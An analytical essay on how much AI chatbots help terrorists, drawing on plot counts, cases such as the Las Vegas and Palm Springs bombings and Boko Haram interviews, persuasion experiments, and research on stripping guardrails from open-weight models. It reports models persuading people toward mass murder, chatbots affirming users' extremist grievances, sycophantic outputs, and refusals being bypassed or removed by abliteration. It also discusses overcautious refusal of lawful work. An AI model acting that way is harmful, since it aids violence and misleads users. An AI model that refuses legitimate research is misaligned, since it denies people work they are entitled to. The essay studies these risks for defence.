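Such a trial would show how people use the answers, which a comparison of two texts can't. Volunteers may misunderstand a good answer, fail to notice a wrong one or ask a follow-up question that saves a failing attempt. The trial would also show who benefits. A chatbot might help beginners a lot and experts not at all, or the reverse if only experts can spot its mistakes.

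These trials are expensive because a modest effect takes many people to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about

n = 7.85 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

people in each group, where 7.85 comes from the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives and the 80 per cent chance of detection. A trial with 20 people in each group would probably find no significant difference, and readers could easily mistake that for proof that there was none.

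### Twelve deaths or seventy

Researchers can also look for uplift in real plots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, analyses 12 plots involving 15 people. Six of the plots ended in attacks, which killed 12 people. The plotters used ChatGPT in eight of the 12 cases, but that may only reflect how many people use it, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT has weaker safeguards than its competitors.

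Tech Against Terrorism's tracker has much higher figures, with more than 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and over 70 deaths. The two counts differ because they cover different things.

| | ICCT | Tech Against Terrorism's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Europe and North America | Includes Asia |
| Type of violence | Terrorist and extremist plots | Terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence |
| Use of AI | Operational, not propaganda alone | AI as an "operational assistant" |
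| Cases | 12 | More than 30 |
| Deaths | 12 | More than 70 |

Geography explains a good part of the gap, because ICCT's study leaves out India. A car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed at least a dozen people in November 2025, as many as all the attacks in ICCT's set combined. According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism cites this attack as an early lethal example of AI being used operationally. The tracker also covers "mass violence", so it can include shootings with no clear ideology, such as the one at Tumbler Ridge, which fit less easily into a study of terrorism and extremism.

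Both organisations count everyone who died in an attack, however small the AI's part. In the Red Fort case, the plotters' "in-house engineer" had researched the bomb with ChatGPT and YouTube. The dozen deaths are therefore linked to YouTube as much as to ChatGPT, and the count doesn't measure how much either contributed.

Each total is also incomplete. Police often take months to examine a suspect's devices and may never publish what they find, so Hadley regards arrests and prosecutions as a lagging indicator. The public usually learns little at first. In August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. ICCT reports that the police alleged he had used AI in "the potential planning of an attack", but they haven't released the details.

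Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025. Some increase is likely as more people use chatbots, even if the tools are useless to attackers. If, hypothetically, four in ten people of a plotter's age use chatbots, about four in ten plotters will have a chat history, just as nearly all of them have a search history. To show that chatbots make attacks more likely, researchers would have to find that attackers use them more than similar people who don't attack anyone, or that plots involving a chatbot succeed more often than those without one. Broekaert and Webber's count doesn't include either comparison.

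### Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Florida State

Three American cases from the first half of 2025 show how different the chatbot's role can be.

On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. The police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. Some of the questions were mundane, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Livelsberger had years of military training, so his case is weak evidence that a chatbot can teach a novice to carry out such an attack.

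In May, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. According to a federal court filing, records from an AI chat application showed that he had researched explosives. Officials didn't name the application at the time. Bartkus's use of the chatbot was closer to technical research than in the Las Vegas case. But prosecutors also charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying him with materials, and said Park had stayed at Bartkus's home before the attack. Even with the full chat log, it would be hard to tell what Bartkus learned from the chatbot and what he learned from Park or from reading.

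The third case is the shooting at Florida State University in April, in which two people died. Chat logs show that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT about guns, when a campus building was busy and how the country would react to a shooting there. The chatbot gave him everyday information and was perhaps a sounding board. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in 2026. The company said that ChatGPT had given factual, publicly available answers and hadn't encouraged violence.

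OpenAI has made much the same defence in the Las Vegas and Florida cases, that a search engine could have found the same information. That may well be true of each answer. But the Florida questions were alarming because of their combination, which a search engine that handles each query separately would also miss. If Ikner had asked a person the same questions over a few days, that person might have become worried and told someone.

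### What former Boko Haram members describe

The best evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. The interviewees came from both main factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State. They said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

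They described a well-organised operation. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI, and one session drew about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions set up specialist units that managed accounts, paid for subscriptions and put questions to the chatbots. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who relayed the answers.

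The former members said they had used AI before, during and after attacks to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, refine explosive devices and work out why an operation had gone wrong. They credited it mainly with more powerful explosives and smaller, better-coordinated units. One recalled sending 200 fighters into an attack in which 60 died, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

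Not all the advice was good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" while AI "gives you accuracy", but the motorcycle training still involved deadly trial and error. Glazzard and colleagues call this a false affordance, and it suggests that users' enthusiasm is a poor measure of how much the tools help.

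These accounts are still strong evidence that jihadists have operational uses for AI. An armed group that trains commanders, creates special units and pays for subscriptions evidently believes that AI helps it. ADF Magazine quotes a former member who compared the chatbot to "a human robot". Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that her own research also showed terrorists using AI more for practical assistance than for futuristic weapons. The group's use of AI remained conventional, though some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

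It is less clear how much the chatbots helped. Former members had to remember conversations from months or years earlier, and they may have remembered good stories about AI better than dull ones. The interviews record what people believe a chatbot did for them, but confirming what it wrote would require the logs. The 57 interviews also came from just 27 people, so they aren't 57 independent accounts. Juelich had been working on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she said that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building. Her experience is a reason to take the interviews seriously, but it also makes them hard for another researcher to repeat.

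The foreign trainers may also explain the improvements. They arrived in the same years as the chatbots, through networks that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If the explosives became more powerful after a visit, the cause may have been the trainers' own knowledge or simply the group's growing experience. Former members might sincerely credit the AI for improvements that came partly from the trainer who brought the laptop.

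It's also unclear which generation of chatbots the interviews describe, because Small Wars Journal dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. Juelich claims less than some of the coverage does. According to HSToday, her study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

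### Used, helped or needed

Different evidence is needed to show that an attacker used a chatbot, that it helped him, and that the attack would have failed without it, though people often move from one claim to the next. A chat log is enough to show that he used it. To show that it helped, someone has to establish that an answer made the attack easier, quicker or more likely to succeed than his other sources would have. A log can't show that the attack would have failed without the chatbot, because it doesn't record what would have happened otherwise.

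The record firmly supports the first claim. There are chat logs, police statements and court filings from several countries, and detailed interviews from Nigeria.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots help attackers. In interviews, former Boko Haram members describe specific improvements, and an engineer who researches a bomb with ChatGPT presumably finds the answers useful. The comparison with web searches also suggests that some models can provide more than an ordinary search. But the interviews rely on self-report, and the comparison covers only texts, which the organisation that designed the test also graded. Chatbots have probably helped some attackers, mostly by saving them time and effort, but nobody has measured by how much.

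There is no good evidence for the third claim in any of the cases described here. That doesn't make it false, and a simple example shows why cases like these could hardly establish it. Suppose that a chatbot raises a plotter's chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent and never makes anyone less likely to succeed. Out of 100 plotters who use it, 50 succeed, and 40 of those would have succeeded anyway. The share of successful attacks that depended on the chatbot is

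(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20 per cent.

If this applied to the six completed attacks in ICCT's set, about one of them would have failed without the chatbot. Investigators who studied all six would probably conclude, correctly, that most would have happened anyway, and would struggle to identify the exception. So a chatbot could cause a serious number of deaths across many plots even if nobody could prove that any particular plot depended on it. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a transformation, but case histories would be a poor way to detect the gradual harm that worries Hadley.

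Better evidence would probably require different institutions to share what they know. AI companies have the conversations, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers such as Juelich have interviews. Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared government officials and company representatives could compare this evidence. With a chat log and a reliable account of what a plotter already knew, investigators could at least judge whether he learned anything new from a particular answer. The centre would also give governments more access to what people tell chatbots, so it would raise the privacy concerns that Geist and others have about reports to the police.

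### Innocent questions and bypassed refusals

The cases also differ in whether anyone had to get past a safeguard. Boko Haram did, according to former members, who said that chatbots sometimes refused to answer and that trained users got round the refusals with outside help and several accounts. These methods took training, and the study didn't test whether they would work against the latest safeguards, so ICCT goes too far in concluding from it that terrorists can easily bypass all the guardrails. Some of the group's requests were also for general information that a chatbot would have had little reason to refuse.

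The group could choose among at least six chatbots, which limits what any one company can achieve. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that its safeguards are built to refuse requests about attack planning and explosives. But Juelich argues that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if others don't care, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". She may be overstating this a little, since switching to a less capable chatbot or starting again with a new account still takes an attacker time.

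In Las Vegas and at Florida State, by contrast, the known questions seem to have been ordinary enough not to need a jailbreak. (Too little is public about Palm Springs to tell.) Jailbreaks also made little difference in a 2024 study cited by Glazzard and colleagues, in which testers seeking material useful to terrorists succeeded almost as often by simply asking.

The benchmarks mostly measure whether a chatbot refuses a request that is harmful on its face, or would be if the user didn't claim to be a researcher. That is a fair test of what Boko Haram's specialists were trying to do, but a much poorer test of a student who asks when a building is busy. A chatbot could refuse every harmful request in the benchmark and still answer the student, as it should in most conversations.

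## Whether machine-written extremist propaganda persuades

### No secret to withhold

Uplift works differently for propaganda than for attack planning, because the harm from propaganda depends on how it affects readers. For attack instructions, investigators can ask whether the person already had the information and whether the method works. But a recruiter needs no secret information, because extremist movements publish their arguments as widely as they can. A recruitment post may also work despite factual errors, since readers can believe false claims.

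A crude formula separates two ways in which a chatbot could help a movement:

recruits = people reached × share of them who join.

A chatbot could help extremist propaganda reach more people by producing more text in more languages. It could also win over a larger share of readers by writing more convincingly or by talking to each reader individually. Nobody can ethically measure that share in an experiment, because that would mean trying to turn volunteers into terrorists, so researchers have measured persuasion on milder subjects.

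### GPT-3 against foreign propagandists

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment based on six articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write three articles on each of the same subjects. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, each of whom read articles on two of the subjects. For comparison, everyone also rated the main claims of the other four articles without reading anything about them.

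| What people had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three written from better instructions | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. Goldstein and colleagues picked the "best" article on each subject by its survey results, so some of those articles probably scored well by chance. A propagandist without a survey would have to guess which article would work best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also repeats a selected result. It lists the effect as 21.2 percentage points, which matches the result without the two weak articles, while the effect of all the GPT-3 articles was 19.1 points.

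The model was therefore about as persuasive as professional propagandists. Using it wouldn't improve a skilled propagandist's articles, but it would save a good deal of work. It would help more when writing in an unfamiliar language, since the real articles contained typos and bad grammar.

One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall on the Mexican border. Most readers had probably never thought about this, so a short article had few existing opinions to overcome. Readers could agree with any of the claims without having to do anything, and they gave their opinions in the same survey in which they read the articles. Someone considering joining a violent movement, by contrast, has to think about prison, death and what their family will say.

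### Chatbots against champion debaters

Newer models can be more persuasive than people, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

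| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the proposals, were paid £30 an hour to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

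The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants were poor at telling when a partner was making things up. This is concerning because propaganda doesn't have to be accurate.

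The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI therefore kept a real but small lead of 1.5 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

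### From an opinion to a violent movement

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremist propaganda than British policy is, because many extremist movements use them to recruit. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points.

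Two simple measures reduced the damage. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and hardly changed its ability to talk people out of a theory. But recruitment also relies on anger, loyalty and real injustices, so a ban on false claims would probably weaken it less.

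These participants were chosen because they were undecided. Most people aren't undecided about terrorism, and an argument that moves someone from 55 to 69 on a question about a cover-up may have no effect on someone who finds an extremist movement repellent.

Changing a person's mind is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Across 15 versions of the chatbot, how much a version changed opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing (the correlation was 0.05).

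That result rests on only 15 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. A second finding matters more for recruitment. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but they got signatures mostly from people who already did. If the same is true of extremism, a persuasive chatbot would pose the greatest risk to existing sympathisers who haven't yet acted, and would be less likely to convert people with no interest in the movement.

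Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address. Violence demands far more, and no experiment has measured how quickly persuasion weakens as the action becomes harder and riskier. Participants in these studies were also paid to take part in the conversation, whereas a recruiter has to get strangers to start one and keep going.

Still, a small average effect isn't entirely reassuring, because so few people join violent movements. Suppose sympathy for a movement follows a bell curve and only people four standard deviations above the average would join, which is about 32 in a million. If propaganda raised everyone's sympathy by a tenth of a standard deviation, 48 in a million would join, a 50 per cent increase. If only 15 per cent of that shift lasted, roughly as in the follow-up to the policy experiments, 34 would join.

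This calculation assumes that propaganda shifts the views of people at the extreme as much as everyone else's. It could affect them more, because they are receptive, or less, because they have already heard the arguments. The experiments tested ordinary people on ordinary subjects, so they can't show which is true.

### Which chatbots will try

A persuasive chatbot is useful to a recruiter only if it agrees to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of 600 statements, including 100 that urge something almost everybody condemns, such as mass murder or torture. They instructed each model to persuade a user who disagreed. Another model played the user so that no real person was exposed to the arguments. A grader then decided whether each reply was an attempt to persuade.

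GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 harmful statements, though it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its developers had evidently trained it to recognise requests for help with a crime, but that training often didn't carry over to requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

Some of the 59 attempts may be weak, since the grader made only yes-or-no decisions. It couldn't reliably distinguish stronger persuasion from weaker. On harmful subjects it agreed with human judges 77 per cent of the time, and other graders gave GPT-4o broadly similar rates. The test also has no separate score for terrorist recruitment. Its five categories of harm are violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual abuse of children and torture, although Kowal and colleagues print an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argues for joining the Islamic State.

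Refusal didn't depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which do, refused nearly all the harmful requests, but so did Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, tried to persuade about 30 per cent of the time.

FAR.AI, which led the work, told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts to persuade. The improvement lasted at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade anyone of the harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time.

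Gemini complied with about 90 per cent of the harmful requests on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high setting, which goes against the idea that more reasoning always weakens refusal. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none on any setting, so their training must have mattered more than how much they reasoned. The tests of attack planning did not include this kind of comparison.

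Google had reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models, though it saw no evidence that the model was better at manipulating them. Kowal and colleagues point out that Google's margins of error were very wide. The average effect had risen, but there were too few data points to say much about whether the model had become more persuasive.

### When the user brings the ideas

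In those tests, someone told the chatbot to persuade. A chatbot could also do harm without that instruction, by agreeing with a user who is already drifting towards extremism. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for this in about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots. They posed as users with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant views, and their messages moved from initial curiosity towards harmful action.

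Arya, a chatbot made by the fringe platform Gab, produced most of the dangerous answers, with 162 high-risk responses out of 180. Among mainstream chatbots, about one response in 30 was high-risk, and companion chatbots, which companies market as friends or partners, did worse than general-purpose ones. The dangerous answers usually confirmed a conspiracy theory or a grievance and seldom called for violence.

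The average risk score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 during a conversation, but in 2025 tests by Kowal and colleagues, attempts at persuasion became less common as conversations went on. The two results are compatible because chatbots instructed to persuade tend to drift off topic, while those without such instructions tend to settle into agreeing with the user.

Mainstream chatbots didn't become noticeably more careful as the simulated users moved closer to action. Claude was the only model that consistently calmed the conversation and recognised where it was heading.

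The risk scores describe what the chatbots wrote, and there was no real user whose views could change. Writing after the Las Vegas bombing of January 2025, GNET calls Jaswant Singh Chail's Windsor Castle plot the only confirmed case in which a chatbot helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence. It also mentions a French case, still in court, that may be similar. Such influence is hard to confirm, so there could be more cases, but one confirmed case is weak evidence of how often it happens.

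Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation are building a benchmark for these conversations. They use open-source research to write messages that a vulnerable person might send, then have the messages checked by a panel of specialists, some of whom work directly with people who are leaving extremist movements. A simulated user then talks to each chatbot. Human and AI judges score the whole conversation, with the experts' scores as the standard.

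The expert panel should make the simulated users more believable than ones a language model invents by itself. The two organisations also want to learn what a good intervention looks like, which a count of refusals can't show. They have promised results before the end of 2026.

### How extremists use it

ICCT cites research that documents wide use of AI to make and spread propaganda in jihadist networks and among far-right accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society through violence.

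Finding the material in extremist networks doesn't show that it reached anyone new. A channel can post ten times as much without gaining followers, and its existing followers may even read less of each post. ICCT's count of plots leaves out propaganda, so it can't show whether the material reached new people either.

The evidence on volume is better. *Generative propaganda* reports that a state-backed disinformation campaign's website published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the campaign adopted AI tools. Extremist groups have the same reasons to want text that takes little work to produce. But platforms remove openly extremist accounts and posts, whether a person or a machine wrote them, while a website posing as a news outlet can avoid this obstacle.

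The persuasion experiments tested only text, so they don't show how well AI-made images and video persuade. The strongest of them also tested live conversation, which is different from posting articles or pictures. To copy those results, a group would have to set up a chatbot that talks to potential recruits. AI could add most to a movement's existing abilities by holding these conversations, since a human recruiter can hold only a few at once.

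### What to refuse

Kowal and colleagues argue in their 2026 follow-up for strict limits. They think that even a small success rate could do serious harm on a subject like terrorism, and that AI makes it easy to tailor arguments to huge numbers of people. The results from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also show that developers can stop nearly all of this kind of persuasion.

There is better evidence that AI persuades by making many claims, which it can do easily, than that it persuades by tailoring its arguments. In the experiments with debaters, the AI won by making more claims, and its lead was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants. It didn't need a special argument for each kind of person. But a chatbot tailors its arguments to some extent even if nobody tells it to, because each reply responds to what the other person has just written.

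There is a good case against refusing everything that sounds extremist. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) examines language models as tools for identifying and explaining extremist material, and a model that refused to discuss such material would be useless for that work. Costello and colleagues needed a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories so they could find out how to correct the damage those arguments did, but they report that the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them.

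Caution about harmful subjects can also limit political speech. In the 2025 tests, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the most cautious models on harmful subjects and the only ones to refuse some requests to argue a side on controversial subjects. Writing a persuasive essay about a political dispute is a normal thing for a citizen to do. Refusal can also end a conversation that might have helped, since the chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them.

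Much of the disagreement is about what counts as extremist. RSIS's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* reports that all the AI systems it studied rejected jihadism but gave differing answers about Islamism, a much broader label that covers parties that stand in elections as well as violent groups. A company that treats all Islamism as extremism will block ordinary political argument, while one that looks only for calls to violence may miss the early stages of recruitment.

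Researchers also draw the line in different places. Kowal and colleagues avoid most of the problem by choosing acts that nearly everyone condemns. Dukić and colleagues include content that shows contempt for women or dehumanises migrants, even when it doesn't mention violence. A chatbot could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second without being inconsistent.

The companies' documents don't resolve this. Kowal and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the persuasion they obtained clearly broke the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so all three companies prohibit the worst cases. Users have little guidance on less clear cases, since even the system cards that mention extremism don't define it.

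A narrow rule seems easier to defend than a broad one. A chatbot could refuse to write finished text that urges people to join a violent group or attack someone, and still explain, classify and criticise such text. Like safe completion, this rule would frustrate some novelists. It also wouldn't cover much of what worries Dukić and colleagues, since most of their high-risk answers didn't call for violence. In those cases, it would be better for the chatbot to challenge the user's claims and keep talking.

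Nobody yet knows how well the strictest models make these distinctions. The harmless statements in Kowal and colleagues' test are on questions such as whether cake is better than pie, and every model in the 2025 tests readily argued about those. A more useful test would pair each request for recruitment text with lawful requests from a moderator, a historian and a novelist, and count how many of the lawful ones the chatbot refused.

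## Whether refusal can survive the public release of a model

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refuse nearly all requests for violent persuasion, but they run only on services that their developers or business partners control. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, or weights, can train it just as carefully, but anyone who downloads the model can then change it.

### What a developer gives up

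A company that finds a fault in a model on its own service can replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had. It could also publish a safer version, but someone who wanted harmful answers would keep the old one.

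Users who download a model can switch off any classifier that comes with it, and the developer can't see what they ask. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had run a downloaded model on her own computer, OpenAI would have had no account to flag or conversation to review.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusal, but people can remove it cheaply. Only one person has to succeed in removing the guardrails (one method is called abliteration), because an altered copy spreads as easily as the original. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. If a new defence let only one removal attempt in 200 succeed, and 1,000 people each tried once, independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Everyone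 else could then use the successful person's copy.

According to Tse and colleagues, altering and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism points out that such a group could offer its altered model as an online service, and its customers would then need only an account.

### What altered models do

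Tech Against Terrorism's pilot gave two altered models about 90 requests each. The first complied with 89 per cent of them and the second with all of them. If the second model would refuse 4 per cent of such requests in general, the chance of seeing no refusals in the pilot would be about one in forty.

All 13 altered models in the benchmark's second edition failed, but so did most ordinary ones, so the scores are more informative than the pass/fail results. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after someone removed its guardrails, according to CBS News. With guardrails in place, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so their developers don't seem to have been much worse at training them to refuse.

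Altered versions of new models also appear online sooner than they used to. They took more than 24 days on average in 2024 and now take less than three, according to Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, which summarises a WIRED article. A developer that discovers a serious problem a week after release is therefore probably too late to act before altered copies appear.

Removing a model's guardrails sometimes damages its other abilities, and Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024. An altered version of it may give a would-be attacker a long, confident answer that doesn't work.

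Tech Against Terrorism also found an altered model offered as a paid chatbot with an extremist theme. The seller, who calls himself a National Socialist, had given it a persona, LBC reports. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and wrote a tribute to a named terrorist. Hadley worries most about teenagers who might pay for its companionship.

Apart from this chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using altered models. The former Boko Haram members described using well-known commercial chatbots, and most of the attackers in the documented cases seem to have used them too. However, running a model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, so investigators would find out only if they seized the computer.

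Hadley thinks the sceptics' own account of what terrorists look for in a tool should make people worry more about altered models. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, an altered model fits the description, and no company can monitor how they use it or cut off their access. This is plausible, but ordinary chatbots are even simpler to use and already answer many of the questions that plotters ask. Altered models will probably matter more if commercial services become much stricter.

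### Training a model to resist alteration

One kind of defence simulates the attacker during training. Developers alter a copy of the model, check whether harmful answers return, and adjust the original so that the same alteration works less well. Roughly, they look for parameters θ that minimise

harm(A(θ)) + λ·error(θ).

A(θ) is the model after a simulated alteration, and "harm" measures how readily the altered model gives harmful answers. "Error" measures how badly the unaltered model does ordinary tasks, and λ sets the weight given to this error. Without the second term, training could succeed by producing a model that does everything badly.

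Circuit breaking, another defence, is meant to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that the training pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards a direction unrelated to their original one. The old and new activations should score about 0 on the similarity measure that Pathmanathan and Huang used. Activations on harmless text are supposed to stay the same. If this works, the model can't produce a coherent harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

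In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and could alter every one to give harmful answers while keeping most of its general ability. One defence reduced the harm somewhat, but even before anyone altered it, the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on a general knowledge and reasoning test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one.

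Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, did no better in preliminary tests. New claims about such defences warrant caution. According to Hossain and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred.

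### Leaving the knowledge out

Both of these defences start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and for some they removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for specialist terms, and documents with at least two of them went to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search caught, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

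To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

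On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of specialist biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had only the later defences. Further training on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't weaken the effects of filtering.

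These results are impressive, but 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 10,000 training steps could probably run more. They think collecting good specialist text would be harder, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper has already done much of the work.

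The experiment used small models that don't reason before they answer. A more capable reasoning model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list this kind of inference as an unsolved problem in the field.

OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. For gpt-oss, it reused GPT-4o's weapons filters and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount of that text, and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject still leaves many statements of the same fact, but it does suggest that a filter has to be thorough.

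### Weapons, plans and propaganda

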